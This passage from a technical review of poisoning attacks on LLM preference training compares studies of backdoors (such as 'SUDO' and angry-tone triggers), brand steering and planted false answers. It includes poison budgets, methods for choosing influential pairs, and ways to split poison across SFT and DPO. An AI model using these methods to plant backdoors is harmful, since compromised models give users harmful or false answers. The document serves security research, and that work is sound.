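| 4% | 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Random poison had no visible effect up to 1% of the data and a clear one at 4%. Chosen pairs had a partial effect at 0.5% and a strong one at 4%. The researchers conclude that 0.5% of the data is enough to poison a model through DPO. In GPT-4's ratings, 212 chosen pairs matched 1,700 random ones (3.42 against 3.43), but it took about 425 chosen pairs to match them on the score gap. GPT-4 also rated the model with 4% random poison as more harmful than the one with 5%, so a half-point difference in its ratings may be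 noise.

The 0.5% result also depends on long training. After two passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the model trained with 212 chosen pairs at 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs, so the attack had little effect. With 4% chosen pairs, the rating had already reached 4.18. A developer who stops after one or two passes would probably not see much of a backdoor from 212 comparisons. A lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the starting model, also made the attack stronger.

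Selecting the pairs instead of picking them at random also helped on the other two models. After five passes on Gemma, 1% selected pairs gave a score gap of 5.00, close to the 5.25 from 4% random pairs. On Mistral, 1% selected pairs gave a gap of 4.57, more than the 3.57 from 5% random pairs.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. On Mistral, flipping the 25% of comparisons with the most influence (roughly 10,600 labels in harmless-base) had about the same effect as flipping a random 50% (roughly 21,300). Random poison with a trigger worked better than even the most influential flips without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues call the 25% figure impractical for a real attacker.

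Flipping half of the labels at random makes each label a coin toss, so the data no longer favor safe answers or harmful ones, which explains the 50% figure. Targeted flips erase the preference sooner because they change only labels that favor the safe answer. In the earlier worked example, 70% of the clean labels favored the safe answer, so an attacker could erase the preference by flipping 20% of all labels, all chosen from that 70%. The measured 25% is close to that, although the example is too simple to predict the exact figure.

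The percentage depends on the dataset. Anthropic's core data also contain about 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness, so 10,600 flips would be about 12% of the whole. That is still more than the average Anthropic annotator contributed.

The triggered attack also requires putting a trigger into prompts, which an annotator who can only vote on responses can't do. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers protect prompts from tampering and check for it. If annotators label prompts that someone else wrote, they can carry out only the untriggered attack, which requires poisoning more of the data, a quarter of it.

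### How an attacker picks the pairs

To find the most influential comparisons, the researchers trained a clean copy of the model with DPO. For each comparison they then computed $\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$, the gap inside the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the clean copy had learned to favor the preferred answer. They corrupted the comparisons with the largest gaps. A false label changes the model most on these comparisons, since the model is most confident of the opposite.

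Noise in the honest labels is probably another reason why the choice of pairs matters so much. Anthropic's researchers agreed with only about 63% of the labels they checked. If they were right and harmless-base is equally noisy, 37 of every 100 random flips would mark the safer answer as better and cancel 37 of the others, leaving the net effect of 26 flips. An attacker who could avoid the mislabeled pairs would therefore need only about a quarter as many flips, which alone would account for the fourfold saving on Gemma.

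More elaborate methods did not improve on the simple score. Choosing the pairs whose training updates pointed closest to the average direction for the whole dataset beat random selection but not the score. Using this method to narrow a larger set of high-scoring pairs down to 0.5% or 1% of the data weakened the attack. Spreading the chosen pairs evenly over different kinds of prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the high-scoring pairs were already varied enough.

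To compute the scores, an attacker needs the whole dataset, the starting model's weights and enough computing power to train it. The highest-scoring pairs also depend on the model. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Pairs chosen with the wrong model might therefore work little better than random ones, although Pathmanathan and colleagues did not train one model on pairs chosen with another. An ordinary annotator has none of this access and is closer to the random case, at 4% to 5%.

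Selecting which pairs to poison, instead of picking them at random, also makes the poison easier to find. When the researchers removed the 10% of comparisons that a poisoned Mistral model fitted best, they caught about 60% of the selected poison but little of the random poison. Removing the worst-fitting comparisons, a more familiar defense, missed most of the poison in both cases.

The researchers contrast DPO, at 0.5%, with PPO, for which they cite a minimum of 4%. Part of that gap arises because the DPO figure is for selected pairs and the PPO figure is for random ones. With 10% random poison, the two methods gave similar results, and the researchers say DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random poison. Selecting pairs carefully does reduce the poison needed for DPO. Rando and Tramèr had also selected pairs for PPO, by the gap in a clean reward model's scores, but this helped little.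 That fits their explanation that PPO is hard to poison because there are few harmful answers to reward, which better labels don't change.

### A mood or a subject as the trigger

Attackers can use a cue from ordinary conversation rather than a secret word, which makes the distinction between a hidden trigger and open steering less clear.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make models give harmful answers to violent requests made in an angry tone, whatever words the user chose. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences on topics from sport to family disputes, grouped similar sentences using a language model's embeddings, and picked the most typical one from each group. They added the selected sentences to violent requests from harmless-base and swapped the labels. They poisoned 1% or 10% of the dataset (about 425 or 4,250 comparisons) and trained six models,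 with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, by SFT and then DPO, with poison in both stages.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the share of violent requests that received a harmful answer.

| Poison | Triggers in the poison | Harmful answers, triggers from training | Harmful answers, new angry sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The word "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| 1% | 100 angry sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% |
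| 10% | The word "SUDO" | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| 10% | 2,000 angry sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% |

With the same amount of poison, the emotional trigger worked as well on sentences the model had never seen as the fixed trigger "SUDO" did. It also worked on angry sentences about new topics (71.8% at 1% poison), and a separate attack with fearful sentences gave similar results on smaller models. A vague trigger can therefore work with no more poison than a fixed one if the attacker picks the examples well. With 1% poison, the best choice was 100 sentences repeated about four times each. With 10%, it was 2,000 sentences, and adding more variety made the attack weaker.

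These figures probably overstate what the trigger did. A model poisoned with "SUDO" had not been trained to react to anger, yet it gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests in an angry tone. The researchers also tested for unwanted harm with 50 violent requests without a trigger and 150 ordinary requests. The models with 1% poison gave harmful answers to about 47 of these 200 prompts (24%). Either they often answered violent requests harmfully without any trigger, or the judge rated many answers to ordinary requests as harmful. The researchers report only a combined figure for both kinds of request, and their main comparison has no unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the 71.7% the poison caused.

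The poison was also more concentrated than the 1% rate suggests, because the researchers poisoned only comparisons from the 8,578 Harmless-base prompts they classed as violent. The 425 poisoned comparisons are about 5% of that group, and the 4,250 are about half. Rando and Tramèr's murder-only attack needed fewer comparisons for a similar reason.

The choice of sentences did not depend much on the model, unlike Pathmanathan and colleagues' choice of pairs. When Dutta and colleagues picked the sentences with one small model and attacked another, the rate of harmful answers to new angry sentences fell only from 56.0% to 51.1% at 1% poison. An attacker who does not know which model the developer will train could still use this method.

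An attacker can also use a topic as the trigger, so that nothing has to be added to the prompt. In the DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), any prompt about AI was meant to trigger a negative view. Even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned, that view appeared in only 30% of the Pythia model's answers and 7% of the Qwen2.5 model's.

The models had nevertheless learned the preference in the poisoned pairs. Before DPO, the Pythia model gave the negative answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 6.5% of those pairs, and the Qwen2.5 model did so in 1.3%. After DPO, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%. A model's ranking of two answers can change completely without changing what the model writes. Suppose the negative answer has a log-probability of −200 and the neutral one −190. Training can reverse the order by lowering the neutral answer to −210,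 which leaves the negative answer no more likely than before.

The same researchers had much more success with SFT. When 100 of 10,000 training examples labeled text about AI as negative, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters gave that label to at least 99% of new texts about AI. The comparison is imperfect because a one-word label is easier to plant than an opinion in a longer answer, and the DPO results come from a single run per model. Still, the difference suggests that the training method limited the DPO attack more than any difficulty in learning a subject as a trigger.

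A subject used as a trigger survives editing better than a secret word does. Developers often have a language model rewrite data to produce more of it. When the researchers had three language models rewrite poisoned test questions, the rare-word triggers disappeared from every question, while the subject of AI remained in at least 99.6% of them. A rare-word backdoor that needs little poison in an experiment may therefore fail completely if the developer paraphrases the prompts. The test used SFT data, but paraphrasing would presumably have the same effect on the prompts in preference comparisons.

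### One false answer, with no trigger

*DPOison-VL* tests a narrow form of open steering. The researchers used DPO on 12,283 clean comparisons to train models that read images and text. They wanted the models to make one specific mistake: calling Donald Trump Joe Biden, a red car blue, or a red traffic light green. The test photographs were unaltered, so a user who uploaded an ordinary picture would get the false answer.

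The attacker in this study can add only comparisons whose text and labels are correct. In the poisoned comparisons for the first task, a photograph shows Biden and the preferred answer names him. The attacker changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes training on the picture push the model toward the false answer about Trump. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, averaged over three runs. The last column shows a cruder attack with the same number of comparisons, which left the photographs unchanged and marked the false answer as better.

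| Planted mistake | Poison rate | Poison count | Altered images | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump called Biden | 2% | 246 | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 614 | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 246 | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The swapped labels worked about as well as the altered images, so altering the images makes the poison harder to see but does not explain why so little was enough. The likelier reason is that the goal was narrow. The clean data consisted of general image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture shows. Probably few of those comparisons involved whether a man in a photograph was Trump or Biden, so there was little clean data to counteract a couple of hundred false ones.

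The mistakes also stayed narrow. The poisoned models still identified pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights correctly in 86% to 98% of cases, and their scores on two general tests hardly changed. Poisoning also worked for a somewhat broader goal, making models describe junk food as healthy. With 2% poison, Qwen3-VL-2B gave the false answer in 97% of cases, its 8-billion-parameter version in 87%, and an InternVL3.5 model with 8 billion parameters in 48.5%. The InternVL3.5 model reached 73.5% with 5% poison.

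Moving the altered images to a different model weakened the attack. Images prepared with Qwen3-VL-2B raised the frequency of the false answers by 12 to 58.5 percentage points on three other models. The swapped-label version needs no access to a model.

### Eleven attacks side by side

The table lists one result from each study, but two from Pathmanathan and colleagues because they tested both kinds of attack. "Breadth" means where the behavior was meant to appear.

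| Study | Planted behavior | Trigger | Breadth | What the attacker controls | Poison rate and count | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers | Rare word | Any harmful request | End of prompt, label | 5%, 2,130 | SFT, PPO | Backdoor appeared |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers | Fixed trigger | Any harmful request | End of prompt, label, choice of pairs | 0.5%, 212 | DPO | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5 |
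| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers | None | Any harmful request | Label, choice of pairs | 25%, 10,600 | DPO | Same as flipping 50% at random |
| Dutta and colleagues | Harmful answers | Angry tone | Violent requests | End of prompt, label | 1%, 425 | SFT, DPO | 72% harmful on Llama-3.1-8B |
| *PoisonBench* | Naming a brand or topic | Ordinary question | All requests | End of prompt, preferred answer | 3%, 4,800 | DPO | Under 1% to 82%, by model |
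| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praising or criticizing a name | None | All requests | Text and label of added pairs | 1%, 3,500 | SFT, Best-of-N | 8 of 12 attacks worked |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | None | All requests | Label, choice of pairs | 3%, 9,900 | PPO | Longer answers |
| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | A style, such as cheerfulness | None | All requests | Text of answers | 5%, 13,680 (and 5% of SFT prompts) | SFT, DPO | All five styles appeared |
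| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Negative view of AI | Subject of AI | Prompts about AI | Text of both answers | 10% | DPO | 30% and 7% of answers |
| *DPOison-VL* | Calling a red light green | None | One kind of picture | Images | 2%, 246 | DPO | 98% of pictures |
| Hillel and colleagues | Accepting a false headline | None | One claim | Prompts and votes | 1%, 100 | KTO | 73%, up from 34% |

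The studies use different datasets, models and standards of success, so small differences between rows mean little. Attacks with a trigger used 212 to 4,800 comparisons and attacks without one used 100 to more than 13,000, so having a trigger is a poor guide to how many an attack needs. The breadth of the planted behavior is a better guide at the low end, where two of the attacks with the fewest comparisons plant a single false answer. It is a poor guide for larger attacks, since making a brand name appear in every answer took a third as many comparisons as making the model generally harmful, although both goals cover a similar range of requests.

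### Why a brand is cheap and harmfulness is not

Brand promotion and general harmfulness can both appear without a trigger and on almost any prompt. But the honest comparisons in harmless-base count against harmful answers, while those in SHP contain almost no evidence about Coca Cola. The poisoned answers in SHP were also good answers with a sentence added, so a model could learn to mention the drink without unlearning anything else.

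The starting model also matters. Baumgärtner and colleagues' model already praised the drink in some answers before Best-of-N, but PPO has little to reinforce in a model that refuses harmful requests.

A trigger moves the harmful behavior onto prompts that the honest data don't cover, so those data counteract it much less. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the amount of random poison needed from about half the data to 4% or 5%, roughly a tenfold reduction. When the poisoned pairs were selected rather than random, the reduction was at least twenty-five-fold.

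The same reasoning implies that a trigger should save little poison when the honest data doesn't oppose the behavior, as with mentioning a brand name. A trigger would also require the model to learn when not to mention the name. *PoisonBench* used more comparisons to plant triggered mentions than Baumgärtner and colleagues used to plant mentions without a trigger, and when the trigger was an ordinary question, the attack hardly worked on some models. But the two studies used different training methods and datasets, so this is weak support. A proper test would plant the same name with and without a trigger in one dataset, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did for harmfulness.

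An advertiser might still want a trigger phrase, to keep the developer from noticing, but only users who type the phrase would see the advertisement. A subject such as soft drinks works better as a trigger for advertising, because people activate it by asking about the subject.

Targeted steering takes fewer poisoned comparisons than a universal backdoor in some cases, but not always, despite the common claim. It takes fewer when the target is a single false answer or a name that honest comparisons rarely mention. Steering answer length took more than four times as many as Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, because almost every honest comparison also bears on length. A backdoor can also take about as few comparisons as targeted steering when the attacker can choose which pairs to poison. With the right access, about 200 to 400 comparisons were enough to weaken a model's safety under DPO, close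 to the 246 that made another model misread a traffic light.

A lack of opposing honest data is not always enough for a small amount of poison to work. Using 10% poison to plant a negative view of AI changed only a minority of the models' answers, even though the models learned the poisoned rankings almost perfectly and few honest comparisons can have dealt with that subject. A false label for a traffic light only requires the model to choose between two short answers it can already give. An unprompted opinion has to appear in a long answer that the model writes from scratch, and a preference between two finished texts helps less with that. A small amount of poison therefore seems to be enough only when the honest data contain little that opposes the behavior and the model either already produces the behavior some of the time or learns to write it in training.

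## How poisoning more than one training stage changes the budget

A model can learn to produce a planted behavior in one training stage and be rewarded for it in the next. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues published tests of how much an attacker gains by poisoning both stages, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Under DPO, about two dozen poisoned SFT examples replaced at least 200 flipped comparisons. Under PPO, flipping 5% of the comparisons did almost nothing unless the attacker also poisoned the SFT data. Rando and Tramèr had earlier found 5% to be enough.

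### The set-up

The planted behavior is a universal backdoor whose trigger is a sentence asking for an honest answer. The sentence is ordinary English, unlike "SUDO".

The SFT data contain 20,000 ordinary requests and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the harmful requests and replaces their refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered requests before any preference training. The preference comparisons come from harmless-base, and the attacker corrupts a random part of them as Rando and Tramèr did. Each stage makes one pass through its data.

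The researchers then asked the finished model 250 new harmful questions and counted how often it complied. This count is lenient, since one of the answers they list as compliant offers to help but contains nothing harmful. They therefore also scored the answers with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers.

### Splitting the poison between SFT and DPO

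When the DPO data were clean, the backdoor from SFT almost disappeared at every model size. Poisoned comparisons in the DPO data could plant the backdoor without poisoned SFT data, but they worked better with it.

The researchers compare attacks by adding the two poison rates, so poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons makes a total budget of 1.5%. But the two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The table converts them to counts for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. It assumes that the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in harmless-base, since they do not say how many they used.

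| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Flipped comparisons in DPO | Sum of the rates | Total items | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | 0 | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 2.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | about 450 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.5% (640) | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% (850) | 2% | about 850 | 100% |

Of the two attacks with a "total" of 1.5%, the split attack used about 450 poisoned items and the other about 640, so the split attack did better with 30% less poison. The researchers also point out that poisoning 2% of the SFT data and 0.5% of the DPO data did worse than the split attack despite a greater total percentage, but that attack used fewer poisoned items than the split attack.

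With flips alone, the attack needed between 640 and 850 flipped comparisons to reach 100%. After 22 poisoned SFT examples, 425 flips were enough, so each SFT example saved about ten flips or more. An SFT example can replace that many flips because the attacker writes its harmful answer, which they don't do in a flipped comparison. An annotator who can only label comparisons can't add SFT examples to reduce the number of flips needed.

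The gap in final success is small, at 18 of 250 questions. But the split attack also took effect earlier in DPO training than the attack with 1.5% poisoning in DPO alone, which would matter if a developer stopped training early.

Even the budgets without SFT poison are lower than the 4% to 5% of random flips that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed under DPO. The two results may be compatible, because the threshold in the earlier study was between 1% and 4%. The studies also used different models and triggers, and the share of compliant answers can reach 100% before a judge's ratings of how harmful they are reach the maximum.

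### One attacker or two

Sanderson and colleagues present their results as a warning about several attackers who each look negligible alone, which they call the "single-attacker illusion". The term fits their PPO results better than their DPO results, where one attacker with 640 flips succeeded on 93% of questions. The experiments above also use the same trigger in both stages, as a single attacker would.

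In a separate experiment on Llama-3 8B, two attackers acted independently, each with a different trigger. One poisoned 1% of the refusals in the SFT data (45 examples), and the other flipped 1% of the comparisons used for DPO (about 425). After DPO, the clean reward model gave the model's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers at once gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. In a PPO version with 3% of the comparisons flipped, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other had almost none.

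So the SFT attacker gained little from the DPO attacker's poisoning. It's less clear whether the DPO attacker gained anything, because every run in this test poisoned the SFT data. The smaller poisoning budgets in the table seem to require one attacker with access to both datasets or two who agree on a trigger.

One person can easily poison both datasets if the developer takes SFT examples from the comparisons, as Rando and Tramèr did, because a single flipped label then affects both stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues advise drawing the two kinds of data from different sources, which would prevent this but wouldn't stop an attacker who gets into both sources.

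### Does clean training remove earlier poison?

The researchers conclude that clean preference training only deactivates the SFT backdoor, because poisoning the next stage brings it back. But in the two-stage runs, the poisoned comparisons came straight after the poisoned SFT data, so these runs did not test whether the backdoor recovers after a clean stage.

Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of its comparisons flipped. The backdoor did not return in Llama-3 8B or Qwen3 8B. When the attacker poisoned the DPO data instead of the SFT data, the backdoor lasted through PPO. A clean DPO stage therefore seems to have removed the SFT backdoor for practical purposes, at least against this much poison afterward.

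None of the clean comparisons contained the trigger, so the models must have generalized their refusal training to triggered prompts. Safety training had a similar effect in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which planted a jailbreak backdoor during pretraining. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed their answers, often into broken text, and the researchers suspect the models were too weak to write coherent harmful answers.

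Clean DPO does not remove every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted behavior was to run a malicious command, and the trigger that worked best was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. With 0.1% of its pretraining text poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered prompts after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO on Anthropic's safety comparisons, and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

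The difference probably depends on whether the clean data train the model against the backdoor's behavior. Comparisons that reward refusals do this for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but not for one that makes it run commands on a computer. The German backdoors that Souly and colleagues weakened with English answers to German questions fit the same explanation. If so, a developer can rely on a later stage to clean up an earlier one only when the later stage's data contain the right kind of counterexample.

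### Under PPO, flipped comparisons need a head start

Sanderson and colleagues found a success rate near zero after PPO when they flipped 5% of the comparisons (about 2,130) but kept the SFT data clean. Poisoning the SFT data and then running PPO with a clean reward model also failed. In Llama-3 8B, the clean reward model scored answers to triggered and untriggered prompts about the same.

With 2% of the SFT refusals poisoned and 5% of the preference comparisons flipped, the backdoor survived PPO in Llama-3 8B and the two larger Qwen3 models. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, or 22 examples, was enough to separate the scores clearly. Poisoning more of the SFT data made the triggered answers more harmful, even where the success rate hardly changed.

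This fits the explanation that PPO can reinforce only what the model already writes. After poisoned SFT, the model complies with most triggered requests, so the flipped comparisons only have to preserve that backdoor by keeping the reward model from penalizing compliance.

The smallest Qwen3 model's triggered and untriggered answers stayed nearly indistinguishable even with 2% of the refusals poisoned and 10% of the comparisons (about 4,250) flipped. The researchers attribute this resistance to a capacity threshold, but the same model was large enough to learn the backdoor from SFT and again from DPO. Dutta and colleagues also reported PPO backdoors in models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters. The resistance may be due more to this particular model, or to these PPO settings, than to the model's size.

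The paper attributes its full grid of PPO success rates to the smallest Qwen3 model, but this is probably a mistake, since the grid contains successful attacks. The Llama-3 8B scores independently support the main finding, since they showed a gap between triggered and untriggered answers only when both stages were poisoned.

### The conflict over 5%

The table sets the PPO results beside each other.

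| Study | Poison in the SFT data | Flipped comparisons | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | The same flipped items | 5% (2,130) | Backdoor appeared |
| Sanderson and colleagues | None | 5% (2,130) | Almost no effect |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 90 harmful answers | 5% (2,130) | Worked on three of four models |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes, also from flipped items | 1% (425) | About 62% harmful answers to violent requests |

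The obvious explanation is that the 5% figure always depended on poisoned SFT data. However, Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their attack also works when the SFT data are benign. The footnote gives no figures. If it is right, something else must account for the conflict, and the two studies differ in several ways:

- **Refusals.** Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data included thousands of plain refusals. Rando and Tramèr's came from Anthropic's preferred answers, which are often vague or evasive. A model with more practice at refusing gives PPO fewer harmful answers to reinforce.
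- **Trigger.** "SUDO" is a rare string, while the newer study used an everyday sentence. In *PoisonBench*, unusual triggers often worked far better than ordinary wording.
- **Test questions.** Rando and Tramèr tested on prompts from the collection they had poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues tested on questions from their SFT data's source, so a backdoor learned from the comparisons had to carry over to a different style of request. Under DPO it did carry over, so this can explain only part of the gap.
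- **Training.** Sanderson and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights during PPO, with a penalty coefficient of 0.3 for moving away from the starting model. They raised the learning rate to compensate for the smaller set of weights. Rando and Tramèr tuned their own penalty and training length.
- **Models.** Rando and Tramèr used the older Llama 2.

Rando and Tramèr looked for a drop in reward-model scores, which is easier to achieve than full compliance. Sanderson and colleagues found no such drop in Llama-3 8B either, so the difference in how the studies measured success matters less than it might seem.

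The refusals and the SFT poison are the strongest candidates, because both affect how often a model writes something harmful before PPO begins. Rando and Tramèr found that their models trained with SFT alone did not become more harmful when the trigger was present, which seems to count against the SFT poison. But they evaluated only the most likely answer to each prompt, while PPO samples answers at random. If the poison had raised the chance of a harmful answer from, say, one in a thousand to one in fifty, their evaluation would have missed it and PPO could still have amplified it. Rerunning the 5% attack with and without poison in the SFT data would show whether the SFT poison matters.

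Dutta and colleagues' figure of 62% at a 1% poison rate overstates the trigger's effect, though it seems to put the PPO budget far below 5%. The models were poisoned with "SUDO" in both stages. When the researchers replaced "SUDO" with angry sentences the models had never trained on, 42% to 44% of the answers were still harmful, so the trigger itself may account for only about 20 points. Raising the poison rate to 10% lifted the 62% to just 70%. The poison was also concentrated on violent requests, as in their DPO runs.

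### What a quoted budget covers

The number of poisoned comparisons an attacker needs depends on whether other training stages are also poisoned. *PoisonBench* and Wang and colleagues' work on answer length both used clean SFT data, so an attacker who could also poison that data might need fewer comparisons than they report. Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the comparisons, so an attacker who could poison only the comparisons might need more. In the DPO experiments above, complete success required poisoning about 1% or 2% of the same comparisons, depending on whether 22 examples in another dataset were also poisoned.

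Many developers now follow preference training with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards, such as whether a math answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this stage uses no preference labels, so an attacker who corrupts comparisons cannot poison this stage unless untrusted computers generate the answers used for training. But an attacker can also poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor at this stage with about 200 poisoned prompts among 8,000 to 13,000 training problems, without altering the program that checks the answers.
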